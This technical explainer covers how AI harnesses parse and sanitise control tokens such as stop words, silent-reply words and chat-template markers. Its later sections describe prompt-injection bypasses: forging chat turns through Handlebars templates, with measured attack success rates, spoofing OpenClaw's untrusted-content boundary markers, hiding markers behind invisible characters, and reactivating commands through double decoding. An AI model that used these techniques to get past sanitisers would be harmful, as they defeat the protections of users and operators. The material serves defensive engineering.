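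Slash commands, such as /my-bot, start a workflow from a comment. According to GitHub's *Command Triggers*, the command must be the first word, which prevents accidental triggers. Since a change described in GitHub's *Fix missing JavaScript files and implement security sanitization features* (2025), the sanitiser has likewise put backticks around a slash command only at the start of a text. This step leaves mentions in the middle of a sentence unchanged, as they can't start a workflow, so it changes very little ordinary text.

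The same change replaced the angle brackets in HTML tags with parentheses, so that `<script>` became `(script)`, except in a few formatting tags. Programmers also use angle brackets outside HTML, as in the data type name `VBuffer<float32>`. In March 2026, a further change on GitHub exempted code blocks and inline code from this step.

Template delimiters caused a similar problem. Many template programs treat a pair of opening braces as the start of a command, so the sanitiser writes `{{` as `\{\{`. Elastic, a software company, uses double braces in its documentation for names that it fills in later. According to a bug report on GitHub, an agent reviewed a page of this documentation and proposed a corrected line in a suggestion block, which a person can apply with one click. The sanitiser added backslashes inside the block, so when someone clicked, GitHub wrote them into the file and the name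 no longer worked.

The backslash is an escape character, but nothing in this chain decodes it, so it stays in the text. That does little harm in a comment, where a person can read past it. But a program copies the contents of a suggestion block into a file, so the characters there must be exact. For lines with double braces, one set of agent instructions on GitHub worked around the fault by having the agent describe the replacement in prose instead of using a suggestion block.

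The bug also broke GitHub's own *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which requires a sanitiser to leave code blocks and inline code alone. The specification says that sanitising loses information on purpose, because keeping the original would invite attempts to get round the sanitiser. The current sanitiser replaces web addresses outside an approved list with "(redacted)", and the specification calls for a separate log of what was removed. If a workflow needs a value to arrive intact, such as the version of the code an agent has reviewed, it can put the value in a field called "data", which the sanitiser preserves and adds to the comment as a block of JSON. A hidden HTML comment would not work, because the sanitiser deletes them.

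GitHub's *Add Unicode hardening to markdown sanitization functions* (2026) shows how a sanitiser can alter text that contains no command. In February 2026, GitHub began deleting zero-width characters and converting full-width letters to ordinary ones, so that attackers could not use them to get a command past the filter. An automated reviewer pointed out that some emoji consist of several symbols linked by zero-width joiners. Without the joiners, a family emoji becomes separate people. The reviewer suggested either making an exception for emoji or accepting the loss and documenting it.

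The sanitiser had more than one branch, and one that filtered mentions ran its own sequence of steps. The Unicode step and the March exemption for code therefore each had to be added to both sequences. In April 2026 GitHub repaired a branch that had been skipping some of the steps. The function that cleans incoming text calls the shared core, so it gained the Unicode step without being edited.

### Choosing by reader

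The best way to rewrite a command word depends on what reads the text after the parser. If that is a program the engineer controls, an escape is usually best, because the program can decode it and recover the original text. If the engineer can't add a decoder, an escape permanently changes the text, as the backslashes did in Elastic's files.

If the parser ignores quoted commands, quoting is the better choice for text that people will read and copy. The engineer should check the parser's rule first, since backticks stop GitHub from notifying someone but have no effect on a substring search. If the parser has no such rule, inserting a visible character, such as a hyphen, keeps the command recognisable. The manual can then include an instruction to remove the hyphens.

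A placeholder suits text whose readers don't need the exact value, such as a public comment with an untrusted link. The harness can keep the original in a log, as long as no parser in the inventory reads the log. Deletion is best for characters that nobody would miss, and even then it's worth checking, as with the emoji. Using invisible or look-alike characters is usually a poor choice, because they mislead anyone who copies the text and a later program may undo the change.

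Hyphens and other readable rewritings protect only against parsers, since a language model may still recognise the command.

Several readers often receive the same text, so it is safer to store the original and rewrite a separate copy for each reader just before delivery than to rewrite the text once for all of them. In the @@END@@ harness, the stop parser would receive the encoded page, while the terminal would receive a copy of the original with only the invisible bytes that start escape sequences replaced. The user would see @@END@@ as the manual's author wrote it, and the session would stay open.

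## Preventing accidental commands without damaging ordinary mentions

A fetched manual page only mentions @@END@@, but the model's own replies can contain the token either as a command or as a mention. A harness can make the error of acting on a mention, or the opposite error of damaging or blocking legitimate text. Missing a real command belongs with the second error, and it leaves the session open after the model has finished its work.

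### Who bears each error

Both errors affect a small group of people. Someone who asks for recipes will never type @@END@@, but the author of the manual may mention it on every page, and someone debugging the stop parser may mention it in every message. People who paste logs can encounter either error without knowing that the log contains a control token.

An accidental command is often easy to notice because a session closes or a tool runs, but damage to ordinary mentions can be harder to spot. If a sanitiser deletes the chat markers from a pasted log, the model analyses a different log from the person's, and its answer may still look reasonable. A refusal is visible, but it leaves the person without an answer.

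### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a harness handles 10,000 messages from users, tools and the model, and 40 of them contain @@END@@. In 30, the token is a mention, and in the other 10 the model uses it to close the session. These numbers and the breakdown below are invented.

| Where the token stands | Mentions | Real commands |
|---|---|---|
| In a line with other text | 24 | 1 |
| On its own line in a longer message | 5 | 3 |
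| Alone, as the whole message | 1 | 6 |

A substring rule acts on all 40. An own-line rule ignores the top row, which prevents 24 accidental commands but misses one real one. A whole-message rule acts only on the bottom row, so it wrongly acts on one mention and misses four real commands.

The best rule depends on how bad a missed command is compared with an accidental activation. If it is k times as bad, the best rule minimises the number of accidental activations plus k times the number of missed commands.

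| Rule | Accidental activations | Missed commands | Cost if k = 1 | Cost if k = 5 | Cost if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Own line | 6 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 56 |
| Whole message | 1 | 4 | 5 | 21 | 201 |

Whole-message matching does the least harm when k is below 5/3, own-line matching when k is between 5/3 and 24, and substring matching when k is above 24. For @@END@@, k is probably small, because a missed command leaves a session open until someone closes it, while an accidental one can make the user lose an unfinished manual.

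Three quarters of the substring rule's activations are mistakes, and they all affect people who were discussing the command. Overall accuracy would mostly hide this problem, because the substring rule handles 99.7% of the 10,000 messages correctly and the whole-message rule handles 99.95%.

For an emergency stop, k is large, because an agent that misses the command may go on deleting files. A system can catch more of these commands by accepting more forms of the command without accepting them in more positions. In February 2026, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw (2026) began accepting stop phrases such as "please stop", versions in other languages, and trailing punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The phrase still has to stand alone, so "please stop using semicolons" doesn't stop the agent.

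### Measuring the damage to quoted markers

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, measured how several defences affect text that contains chat markers. They wrote 200 test items, each with a short block that resembles a log. In one item, a line reports that a gateway has written a prompt to its audit log, and the prompt follows, including its markers. The markers always come from the chat template of the model under test.

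In each item, the model must copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers, or rewrite the block with REDACTED in place of each marker. Yang and colleagues ran the test on five open-weight models and averaged the scores.

| Treatment of the markers | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Delete them | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
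| Replace them with a placeholder | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Substitute full-width look-alikes | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Keep the text, encode it as ordinary tokens | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

The score with no defence is surprisingly low, given that the text is unaltered. Yang and colleagues explain that to copy a marker, the model has to output a reserved identifier that ends its turn, so it stops partway through the answer. This explains the poor copying but not the 6.4% on counting, where the correct answer is just a number. The counting score is probably low because the markers in the log also enter the prompt as reserved identifiers. The model may then treat them as real turn boundaries and lose track of the block.

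Deleting the markers is worse because it removes the answer from the prompt. A placeholder or a look-alike still shows where each marker was, which is enough for counting and redacting. Both treatments beat ordinary encoding at redaction. But neither gives the model the original characters, so no model copied a single block correctly with either.

Ordinary encoding keeps every character, and the tokenizer treats the markers as plain text. It still scored 59.9% overall, with most errors in counting and redacting, so some of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves.

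The defences made almost no difference to ordinary work. On 296 questions without an attack, such as judging whether a review was positive, average accuracy stayed between 88.6% and 89.1% under all five treatments. A team that tested its sanitiser only on such questions would conclude that it had no drawbacks.

The blocks are synthetic, and Yang and colleagues caution that the test doesn't show how often such text occurs in practice. It might almost never appear in a customer service harness but appear every day in a coding assistant for people who build chat software.

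### Coding tools that refuse a file

A coding assistant can also block the text altogether. In *Disallowed special token found*, a thread on the forum of Sourcegraph, a company that makes coding tools, krzysztop reported that the assistant stopped with an error on files from a project that teaches how language models work. The files contained the marker that opens a chat turn. krzysztop asked how to make the assistant accept such files as context, and was told that users couldn't change the check because it was meant to prevent prompt injection.

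krzysztop then suggested an escaping mechanism like the one in HTML, which would replace the markers with safe words. The thread was last active in May 2025, and nobody had answered the suggestion.

The same thing happened with Auggie, a coding agent from Augment. quan-ngo-ts, in *[Bug][Severe]: Disallowed special token found*, asked version 0.17.0 to view a JavaScript file containing the marker that closes a turn, and the agent stopped. The report suggests filtering such markers out of tool results and user input.

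Filtering would let the agent continue, but the agent would read text that differs from the file on disk. If it then wrote that text back, it would delete the marker from the source code. An escape avoids this only if the tool decodes the text before writing the file. Until the tool does that, the check stops people from using the assistant on the software that most often contains these markers.

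### OpenClaw's silent-reply word

OpenClaw uses NO_REPLY to let a model finish a turn without sending anything to the user. In an example from OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush*, the harness asks the model to save important notes to disk before it shortens a long conversation. The model saves the notes and replies NO_REPLY.

The rule for recognising NO_REPLY has changed several times. An older version, visible in OpenClaw's *fix(telegram): split streaming preview per assistant block (#22613)*, matched the word at the end of any reply, even with punctuation after it. If a user asked how to keep the assistant quiet, the answer "Tell it to reply with NO_REPLY." would match, and the user would receive nothing.

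In version 2026.2.26, OpenClaw began to suppress a final reply only if it was just the word NO_REPLY. Longer replies that ended in NO_REPLY now reached the user. But models sometimes added the word to ordinary answers, and users saw it. One test case is "File's there. Not urgent." with NO_REPLY two lines below.

A further change, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): land #31080 from @scoootscooob*, removed NO_REPLY from the end of such replies and delivered the rest. The pattern required white space before the word and nothing but white space after it. It left "NO_REPLY -- nope" unchanged because the word comes first. But it would shorten "The word is NO_REPLY" to "The word is", unless the sentence ended with a full stop.

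### Fragments that appear while a reply is streaming

Streaming makes the decision harder, because the harness has to show or hide text before it has the whole reply. If the first piece is "No", the model may be writing NO_REPLY or "No, that is valid".

OpenClaw's web chat had an earlier, simpler fault. Robby (2026), in *fix(webchat): filter NO_REPLY token from streaming and final replies (#16286)*, found that OpenClaw filtered NO_REPLY from Telegram and Discord messages but not from web chat messages, so web users saw the raw token. The change added the check to both the streamed text and the final message.

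The new check recognised only the complete word, so fragments still got through. The code saved each piece of the reply in a buffer but didn't save the complete word, so the buffer still held the previous fragment and the harness could send it as the final message. OpenClaw's *Gateway*, a later fix, saves the text before checking it and holds back anything that could be the start of NO_REPLY. If the full reply is just "No", the user receives it at the end.

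On Telegram, OpenClaw had the opposite problem because its filter for fragments also caught ordinary text that began with "No". The developers limited the filter to fragments with an underscore, such as "NO_" and "NO_RE". A bare "NO" passes this filter, but it normally stays hidden while the model is still writing because the same change made Telegram wait for 30 characters before showing the first preview of a reply.

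### What OpenClaw's documentation prescribes now

The current rule in OpenClaw's *Messages* treats a reply as silent only if it wasn't cut off and its entire text is NO_REPLY, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding white space. In longer replies, the harness removes NO_REPLY when it stands alone on the first or last line, and delivers the rest.

Everything else is visible text, including `NO_REPLY.` with a full stop, the word in quotation marks, and the word at the end of a sentence, so "The word is NO_REPLY" arrives intact. `{"action":"NO_REPLY"}`, which OpenClaw (2026) had started to suppress in March, also counts as visible text.

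Some ordinary mentions are still lost. If a manual page ends with NO_REPLY on its own line as an example, the example disappears. A code block would prevent this, because the last line would then be the closing backticks. If a Telegram user asks for the word and nothing else, and the model answers without quotation marks, the user receives no reply. The model can avoid this by quoting the word.

OpenClaw now decides once, when the reply is ready, whether it is visible or silent, and records that decision. The programs that deliver and display the reply use the record instead of searching the text again. A reply marked as visible stays visible even if its text is NO_REPLY, so the outcome no longer depends on every channel applying the same filter.

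Two other harnesses also match the whole reply. PraisonAI's *bot intentional silence* describes an optional feature that doesn't treat prose containing NO_REPLY as silence. Hermes Agent's *Gateway response filtering helpers* includes a code comment that replies that only mention the word must reach the user.

Hermes Agent also accepts "SILENT" and "NO REPLY", ignores capitalisation, and removes punctuation from both ends of the reply before checking for a match. This catches a model's small errors, such as `*NO_REPLY*`. But if a user asks whether Anna has written back and the model answers "No reply.", the harness treats the answer as a command and sends nothing, even though the model wasn't referring to the command. A reply consisting only of NO_REPLY in quotation marks is also suppressed, because the harness removes the quotation marks.

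### Four remedies, in order

Teams should narrow the parser's rule first, because this leaves the text unchanged. They can restrict the command's position, as the whole-message rule does, and choose a string that nobody uses in conversation. The model's instructions have to match the rule. For example, OpenClaw's *BOOT.md template* tells people who write startup instructions to have the model reply with exactly NO_REPLY, without punctuation or formatting.

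Good instructions can change which rule is best. Suppose that in the invented example, instructions teach the model to send @@END@@ in a message by itself, so the whole-message rule misses one command instead of four. That rule's penalty becomes 1 + k, which is lower than the own-line rule's 6 + k for every value of k.

A harness should next restrict who may issue the command. Only the model needs to send @@END@@, so the stop parser doesn't need to search users' messages or tool results. AutoGen's "sources" setting restricts its stop word in this way, and OpenClaw never treats a user's text as an instruction to stay silent. Users do send some commands, such as /model. On the LINE messaging service, OpenClaw checks that the sender has permission before it looks for a command. It also keeps the sender's own words separate from the chat history added to the prompt, so a command that someone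 quoted earlier doesn't run again.

Suppose four of the five mentions on their own line came from logs that users had pasted. If the parser reads only the model's messages, the own-line rule causes two accidents instead of six. With the original figures and k = 1, its penalty drops from 7 to 3, below the whole-message rule's 5. This restriction doesn't help when the model itself writes the manual, so most harnesses will need both changes.

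Exempting quoted text is useful only if the parser and the sanitiser follow the same rule. On Telegram, OpenClaw ignores reasoning tags inside inline code and code blocks, so a model can show an example tag without hiding part of its answer. A sanitiser in front of that parser can safely leave code alone. The @@END@@ parser treats quoted and unquoted text alike, so the same exemption there would let an example close the session. If only the parser exempts code, the sanitiser damages examples that were already harmless. The two programs should ideally use the same code to find quoted text, since separate implementations might differ on where an unclosed code block ends.

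Rewriting is the last resort, for mentions that the other remedies leave active and for parsers that the team can't change. No sanitiser can make every text inert, leave harmless text alone and keep the original recoverable, so rewriting always sacrifices at least one of these. It also can't help when the correct answer is just @@END@@, because that answer is identical to the real command. The model would have to add something, such as quotation marks, so that the message no longer matches the whole-message rule.

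When a coding assistant reads files that contain chat markers, it is usually better to keep the characters and have the tokenizer encode them as ordinary text. The assistant could then open krzysztop's files, and the model would receive the markers the project was meant to explain.

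## How a rewritten command becomes active again

When a team has to rewrite a command, code that runs after the sanitiser can make the command active again by joining, decoding, tidying or splitting the text before it reaches the parser. Some sanitisers even create a new command through their own edits.

### Deleting one command can form another

Suppose a sanitiser goes through a text once and deletes every @@END@@. In @@E@@END@@ND@@, it finds one match, starting at the fourth character. Deleting that match joins the @@E on its left to the ND@@ on its right, which forms a new @@END@@.

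MITRE's *CWE-182* calls this weakness "collapse of data into unsafe value" and lists cases from real products. In a file path, `../` means "go up one folder", so web servers try to keep it out of requested addresses. One product's filter deleted each `../` it found, which turned `.../...//` into `../`.

CodeQL is GitHub's tool for finding faults in source code. Its *Incomplete multi-character sanitization* suggests repeating the deletion until nothing matches. A fixed number of passes isn't enough, because an attacker can always add another layer of nesting. For example, deleting every @@END@@ from @@E@@E@@END@@ND@@ND@@ takes three passes.

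Repeated removal can be slow on a text written to exploit it. A text of 70,000 characters can hold 10,000 nested commands, and removing them one layer at a time means reading about 350 million characters. A faster method builds the output one character at a time and removes the last seven characters whenever they spell @@END@@. It reads each character once, and its output never contains a complete command.

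CodeQL's other suggestion is to match single characters instead of the whole command. A sanitiser that deletes every @ needs only one pass, because deleting characters can't create a new @, but it breaks every e-mail address in the text.

A placeholder keeps the text on either side of a removed command apart, provided that the placeholder can't become part of a command. "[command removed]" is safe because it starts and ends with square brackets, which don't occur in @@END@@. The bare word END is easier to read but unsafe. Replacing @@END@@ with it turns @@@@END@@@@ into @@END@@, because two at signs remain on each side of the word.

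A sanitiser that handles several commands has to repeat its whole list of steps until a full pass changes nothing. Suppose one deletes @@END@@ until none is left, does the same for @@STOP@@, and then finishes. The text @@E@@STOP@@ND@@ passes the first step unchanged, and the second step turns it into @@END@@.

Simpler mistakes are also common. Some replacement functions change only the first match unless the programmer asks for all of them, so modern code still repeats the error of the 1998 mail filter, which renamed only one of two ONLOAD attributes. CodeQL's *Incomplete string escaping or encoding* query warns about this. It also warns about code that puts a backslash before each quotation mark but not before existing backslashes. If the text already has a backslash before a quotation mark, this code adds a second. The parser reads the two as one ordinary backslash, and the quotation mark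 then closes the string.

### Normalisation undoes look-alikes and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters computers use, often has several ways to write what people regard as the same text. Normalisation converts them to a single form. Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) also merges characters that differ mainly in style or width. The Unicode Consortium's *Halfwidth and Fullwidth Forms* (2024) lists a compatibility mapping from the full-width at sign (FF20) to the ordinary at sign (0040).

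If a later program applies NFKC to the look-alike ＠＠END＠＠, the parser receives @@END@@ again. That program may normalise text for reasons unrelated to security. Search indexes do it so that more queries match, and some tokenizers do it as their first step.

NFKC doesn't remove zero-width spaces, so a command defanged with one would stay inert, but many filters delete invisible characters. GitHub's sanitiser for model output deletes them and also converts full-width characters to ordinary ones, so it would reactivate a command that a harness had earlier defanged by either method. Neither step removes the hyphens in @@-END-@@.

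One repair is to normalise before sanitising and not afterwards. Another is to use NFC instead of NFKC. The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text, and describes NFKC as losing information and best suited to restricted uses such as identifiers. NFC does not change a full-width at sign, so a harness that only needs accented letters to compare correctly can use it without restoring any commands.

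Normalising and replacing look-alikes are separate operations, and their order can matter. Unicode also publishes a table of characters that people might confuse. paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* argues that the disagreements between this table and NFKC cause trouble for systems that normalise before checking. For example, the table maps the old long s (ſ) to f because the two look alike, while NFKC maps it to s because it is a form of that letter. A sanitiser that uses only the table to look for the command "stop" would convert "ſtop" to "ftop" for the check, find no match, and leave the original in the text. NFKC would later turn it into "stop".

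### Decoding the same text twice

Decoding text one time too many can restore a command, even if each decoding is correct. Web addresses, for example, represent some characters as a percent sign and a two-digit code. An at sign is `%40` and a percent sign is `%25`, so decoding `%2540` once gives `%40`, and decoding it again gives an at sign.

Suppose a web framework decodes each form field before the harness receives it. The harness checks the field for `@@END@@`, and a later function decodes it again because its author didn't know the framework had already done so. If someone submits `%2540%2540END%2540%2540`, the framework decodes it to `%40%40END%40%40`, which passes the check because it contains no at signs. The later function then decodes that to `@@END@@`.

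CodeQL's *Double escaping or unescaping* warns that decoding text twice can make sanitising ineffective, and MITRE advises decoding input once, before checking it. When more than one program handles the text, the inventory of parsers should record which one decodes it, so that the others can treat it as already decoded.

Decoding repeatedly until nothing changes would also catch the submitted text, but it would corrupt pages that only mention an encoded character. For example, a manual page that explains how to write an at sign in a web address has to show `%40`. The browser sends this as `%2540`. Decoding once restores `%40`, but decoding again would turn it into `@`.

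### A command split between two chunks

When a model streams its reply, the harness receives it in chunks that can end anywhere. If one chunk ends with @@EN and the next begins with D@@, a sanitiser that checks each chunk separately will miss the command, but a parser that searches the accumulated reply will find @@END@@.

*The &lt;final&gt; Tag That Ate Your Response*, by Wu Long, describes a related fault in OpenClaw. The assistant put `<final>` tags around some replies and removed the tags while streaming. In the reported case, only three of six lines reached the user, with a stray `<` at the start and `</` at the end, although the session log held the complete reply. Wu Long points out that a tag can be split across chunks, so a pattern applied to each chunk separately can miss it.

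A sanitiser can avoid the problem by holding back any ending that might be the start of a command:

1. Add the new chunk to whatever text the sanitiser is holding.
2. Rewrite the commands in the result, repeating until none is left.
3. Find the longest ending that matches the beginning of @@END@@. Hold it back and send everything before it.
4. When the reply ends, send whatever remains.

If the first chunk is "To close a session, send @@EN", the sanitiser sends "To close a session, send " and holds @@EN. The next chunk, "D@@ alone.", completes the command, so the sanitiser sends "@@-END-@@ alone." If the next chunk had been "TER", the sanitiser would have sent @@ENTER unchanged.

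The sanitiser must apply step 3 to its own output, not to the model's original text. After it rewrites a command as @@-END-@@, the last two at signs could start another command if the next chunk is END@@. It therefore holds back those two characters until it has checked what follows.

Wu Long objects that buffering defeats the purpose of streaming, but the delay is small for a fixed command, because the sanitiser never holds more than six characters of a possible @@END@@. Patterns with no maximum length are a bigger problem. For example, if a command may contain any number of spaces, someone can send its first half followed by spaces, and the sanitiser has to hold them all. The harness then needs a length limit that the parser also enforces.

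A command can form when pieces of text are joined, even without streaming. Suppose a template prints a first name and a surname with nothing between them, and someone enters @@EN and D@@. Each field is inert, but together they form @@END@@. A sanitiser that handles each field separately can't prevent this unless the template puts something between the fields that can't be part of a command, such as a space.

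### HTML escaping in a prompt template

An escape written for a different parser can work as intended and still leave a command active. People use Handlebars, a template language for filling slots in a fixed text, for both web pages and prompts. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a framework for building software on language models, supports Handlebars as a prompt format. Double braces around a slot escape characters with a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, while triple braces insert the value unchanged.

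*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) tested whether this escaping also stops untrusted text from forging a chat turn. Rashidi wrote 16 scenarios, such as summarising a document or sorting e-mail. Each prompt contained a secret, an instruction never to reveal it, an ordinary task and a slot for attacker-controlled text. That text was meant to make the model either abandon the task and output a particular string, or reveal the secret.

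The study covered six families of role markers and a control family with no markers. Rashidi tested each family with and without escaping and repeated everything three times on four models. Including a set of harmless prompts for comparison, there were 5,760 trials.

Before calling any model, Rashidi counted how many kinds of marker the escaping left unchanged. The table shows these counts and GPT-4o mini's attack success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model followed the instructions in the planted text. Each rate comes from 48 trials of the attack that tried to make the model output a particular string.

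| Marker family | Kinds of marker that survive escaping | Success without escaping | Success with escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | None to count | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Human: and Assistant: labels | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-3 | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

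ChatML, Llama-3 and XML markers all contain angle brackets, so HTML escaping changed them all. Llama-2 uses angle brackets for some markers and square brackets for others, and escaping left the square-bracket markers unchanged. Markdown headings and colon labels contain no characters that escaping changes, so the two kinds of slot produced identical text for them.

The four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) are old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. The survival counts depend only on the characters in each marker and the characters that Handlebars escapes, so they will hold for a new model that reads the same markers.

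Even on GPT-4o mini, the fall from 56% to 12% overstates the protection. An attacker could write the instruction without the markers, which worked in 90% of the escaped trials. The comparison is inexact because the markers in the surrounding prompt also differed between families. But an attacker who can choose the wording has no reason to use markers that the escaping will break.

The result depends heavily on the model. Among the others tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini produced the requested string in more than 90% of trials with or without escaping, while Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never did. Rashidi notes that the markers reached all four models as ordinary text through a provider's interface. A server that turns them into reserved identifiers would treat a surviving marker as a real change of role, so escaping would probably matter more there.

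HTML escaping also rewrites quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs, so a model that has to copy a line of a program exactly receives a different line. Rashidi recommends leaving the escaping on because it is "free and harmless", but this isn't true for text that mentions code. It is better to escape the markers of the chat template in use, as Rashidi also suggests. For colon labels this would change many benign transcripts, which is a good reason to choose a template with rarer markers.

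A filter written for the right language can also recognise fewer forms than the parser accepts. CodeQL's *Bad HTML filtering regexp* describes a filter that looks for scripts ending in `</script>`. Browsers also accept `</script foo="bar">` as an end tag, although it is an error in HTML, so a script that ends that way gets past the filter and runs. Repeating the filter doesn't help, because its pattern never matches that script.

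### OpenClaw's boundary markers

OpenClaw puts a boundary marker before and after untrusted text, such as an e-mail or a web page, so that the model can tell where the text begins and ends. The opening marker consists of EXTERNAL_UNTRUSTED_CONTENT and a random identifier between triple angle brackets. An attacker who includes a copy of the closing marker in an e-mail might make the rest of the message look like trusted text. OpenClaw therefore replaces any copy with a placeholder before it adds the real markers.

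Sanitising text for a language model is harder than for a program that searches for the exact marker, because the model may treat an imperfect copy as the real one. The sanitiser therefore searches a folded copy of the text, in which it has replaced full-width letters and look-alike brackets with ordinary ones. Its developers spent part of 2026 adding variants they had missed.

In the first of these repairs, benediktjohannes and shakkernerd added seven pairs of brackets to the six that the sanitiser already folded. The new pairs included French quotation marks, double angle brackets from East Asian typesetting, and several ornaments. The next repair came in March, when urianpaul94 and frankekn made the pattern accept spaces, tabs and line breaks in place of the underscores (*fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants*). They explain in a code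 comment that models may still take these versions for trusted boundaries. They also added a fourteenth pair of brackets.

Both repairs miss some variants. The pattern still doesn't match the three words joined by hyphens, and the folding doesn't convert Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. No source code lists the variants that a model will accept, so developers can only guess which to add.

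A third repair, OpenClaw's *fix*, dealt with markers that an attacker had split with invisible characters. It deletes six kinds of these characters, including the zero-width space and the soft hyphen, from the folded copy before searching it. Folding had previously replaced each character with exactly one other, so a match at position 50 in the copy was also at position 50 in the original. Deleting characters made the copy shorter, but the sanitiser still used positions from the copy to make replacements in the original, which opened a new gap.

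A text with ten invisible characters followed by @@END@@ shows what goes wrong. Counting positions from 0, the two strings look like this:

| Positions | Original text | Folded copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Seven invisible characters | @@END@@ |
| 7 to 9 | Three invisible characters | Nothing |
| 10 to 16 | @@END@@ | Nothing |

The sanitiser finds the marker at positions 0 to 6 of the copy but replaces positions 0 to 6 of the original. This leaves a placeholder followed by three invisible characters and an intact @@END@@. Because the sanitiser reported a match and inserted a placeholder, it appears to have worked.

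With only two invisible characters in front, the replacement would have covered them and the first five characters of the marker, leaving a harmless @@. The marker survives whole only if at least as many invisible characters precede it as it contains. Wu Long's *Invisible Characters, Visible Damage* describes an attack with more than 500 zero-width spaces. OpenClaw's opening marker has 32 characters without its identifier, so 32 invisible characters anywhere earlier in the text would be enough to keep that version intact.

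Harmless text can also contain these characters. A family emoji with four people contains three zero-width joiners, so eleven such emoji contain 33. If a web page quoted the marker after eleven of these emoji, the sanitiser would miss the quotation and overwrite 32 characters of unrelated text.

The tests included with the third repair couldn't reveal this fault. Their input has two invisible characters inside an opening marker and three inside a closing one, with the word "middle" between the markers. The faulty code leaves `>>` from the first marker, removes the "e" from "middle" and leaves `NT>>>` from the second marker. The tests still pass because they check only that both placeholders are present and neither complete marker remains. Comparing the output with the exact expected text would have exposed the fault.

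The offset error is still present in OpenSkyNet's *external-content.ts*, an April 2026 copy of the sanitiser in a project based on OpenClaw. Wu Long suggests making the replacements in the folded copy and passing that copy to the model. The positions are then correct, and the model receives the string that the sanitiser searched.

The invisible characters sometimes carry meaning, contrary to Wu Long's claim. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner in ordinary spelling, and family emoji depend on zero-width joiners. Passing on the folded copy would also turn French quotation marks into angle brackets throughout the text.

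A sanitiser can keep these characters by recording the original position of each character in the folded copy. In the example, the marker's seven characters came from positions 10 to 16, so the sanitiser replaces those positions and leaves the ten invisible characters alone. It should then fold and search the result again, since the text it passes on is not the copy it first searched. This takes more code than Wu Long's repair but does less damage to other people's writing.

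OpenClaw now also removes chat-template markers from wrapped text. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* explains that some local servers convert these markers into reserved token IDs even when they appear in a fetched page. If the sanitiser deletes a marker without replacing it, it has to search again, because the text on either side could join to form another marker. According to OpenClaw, the measure closes one specific gap and doesn't replace restrictions on what the agent may do. OpenClaw also recommends using server settings that split such markers into ordinary tokens, if the server has them.

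### The order of the steps

The @@END@@ harness can avoid most of these failures by doing its work in a fixed order. When a tool fetches the manual page and the stop parser is going to read it, the harness should:

1. Assemble the whole text, or hold back the end of each chunk while streaming.
2. Decode the text once.
3. Normalise it once, if the parser or any program before it would otherwise do so.
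4. Rewrite the commands, and repeat until the parser's own rule finds none.
5. Pass that string to the parser without changing it again.

Step 5 is the easiest to break, because a later edit can look like mere tidying. CodeQL's *Unsafe expansion of self-closing HTML tag* describes code that changes `<div/>` to `<div></div>` after sanitising the values inside the tag. This can let an attacker run a script, even though the expansion seems not to change the page's meaning. If a harness must trim, join or reformat text, it should do so before step 4.

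These steps apply only to the parser's copy. The conversation history should keep the original, because if it stored the rewritten copy, the next turn would decode and normalise that text a second time.

Sometimes someone else runs the last step, as when a hosted service normalises every request. The harness then can't sanitise last, so it must rewrite the command in a way that later steps won't undo, such as by adding hyphens. NFKC, a filter for invisible characters and an extra round of percent-decoding all leave @@-END-@@ unchanged, and the stop parser still finds no command in it.

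## Treating control tokens as ordinary text in the tokenizer

A stop parser compares characters, so an engineer who can't change the parser has to change the text. A tokenizer, however, can encode the same chat marker either as a reserved identifier or as ordinary tokens, so an engineer who controls the tokenizer can choose ordinary tokens and leave the text unchanged.

### How a marker in a message becomes a reserved identifier

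Developers build most of a tokenizer's vocabulary automatically from a large body of text. They then add some strings by hand, including the markers of the chat template. The tokenizer file that comes with a model lists these added tokens with their identifiers. Docs.rs' *fastokens 0.2.0*, the source code of a tokenizer that reads Hugging Face's file format, shows how a program uses the list:

1. Search the text from left to right for any string on the list. If two of them start at the same place, take the longer one.
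2. Replace each match with its identifier.
3. Pass the text between the matches through the usual steps, which normalise the characters, cut the text into word-like pieces and turn each piece into ordinary tokens.

Many tokenizers produce ordinary tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces in an order learned from the training text. Added tokens don't go through BPE, because the tokenizer searches for them and separates them from the rest of the text first.

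The search usually runs on the whole prompt, after the chat template has combined its own markers with the messages. Suppose a model's template opens the user's turn with @@USER@@, opens the model's turn with @@MODEL@@ and closes each with @@CLOSE@@. The user asks, "What does @@MODEL@@ do?"

| Piece of the prompt | Who wrote it | What the tokenizer produces |
|---|---|---|
| @@USER@@ | Template | 900 |
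| What does | User | Ordinary tokens |
| @@MODEL@@ | User | 901 |
| do? | User | Ordinary tokens |
| @@CLOSE@@ | Template | 902 |
| @@MODEL@@ | Template | 901 |

Identifier 901 appears twice, and nothing in the sequence shows that the user typed one of them. The model therefore receives a marker for the start of its own turn in the middle of the question.

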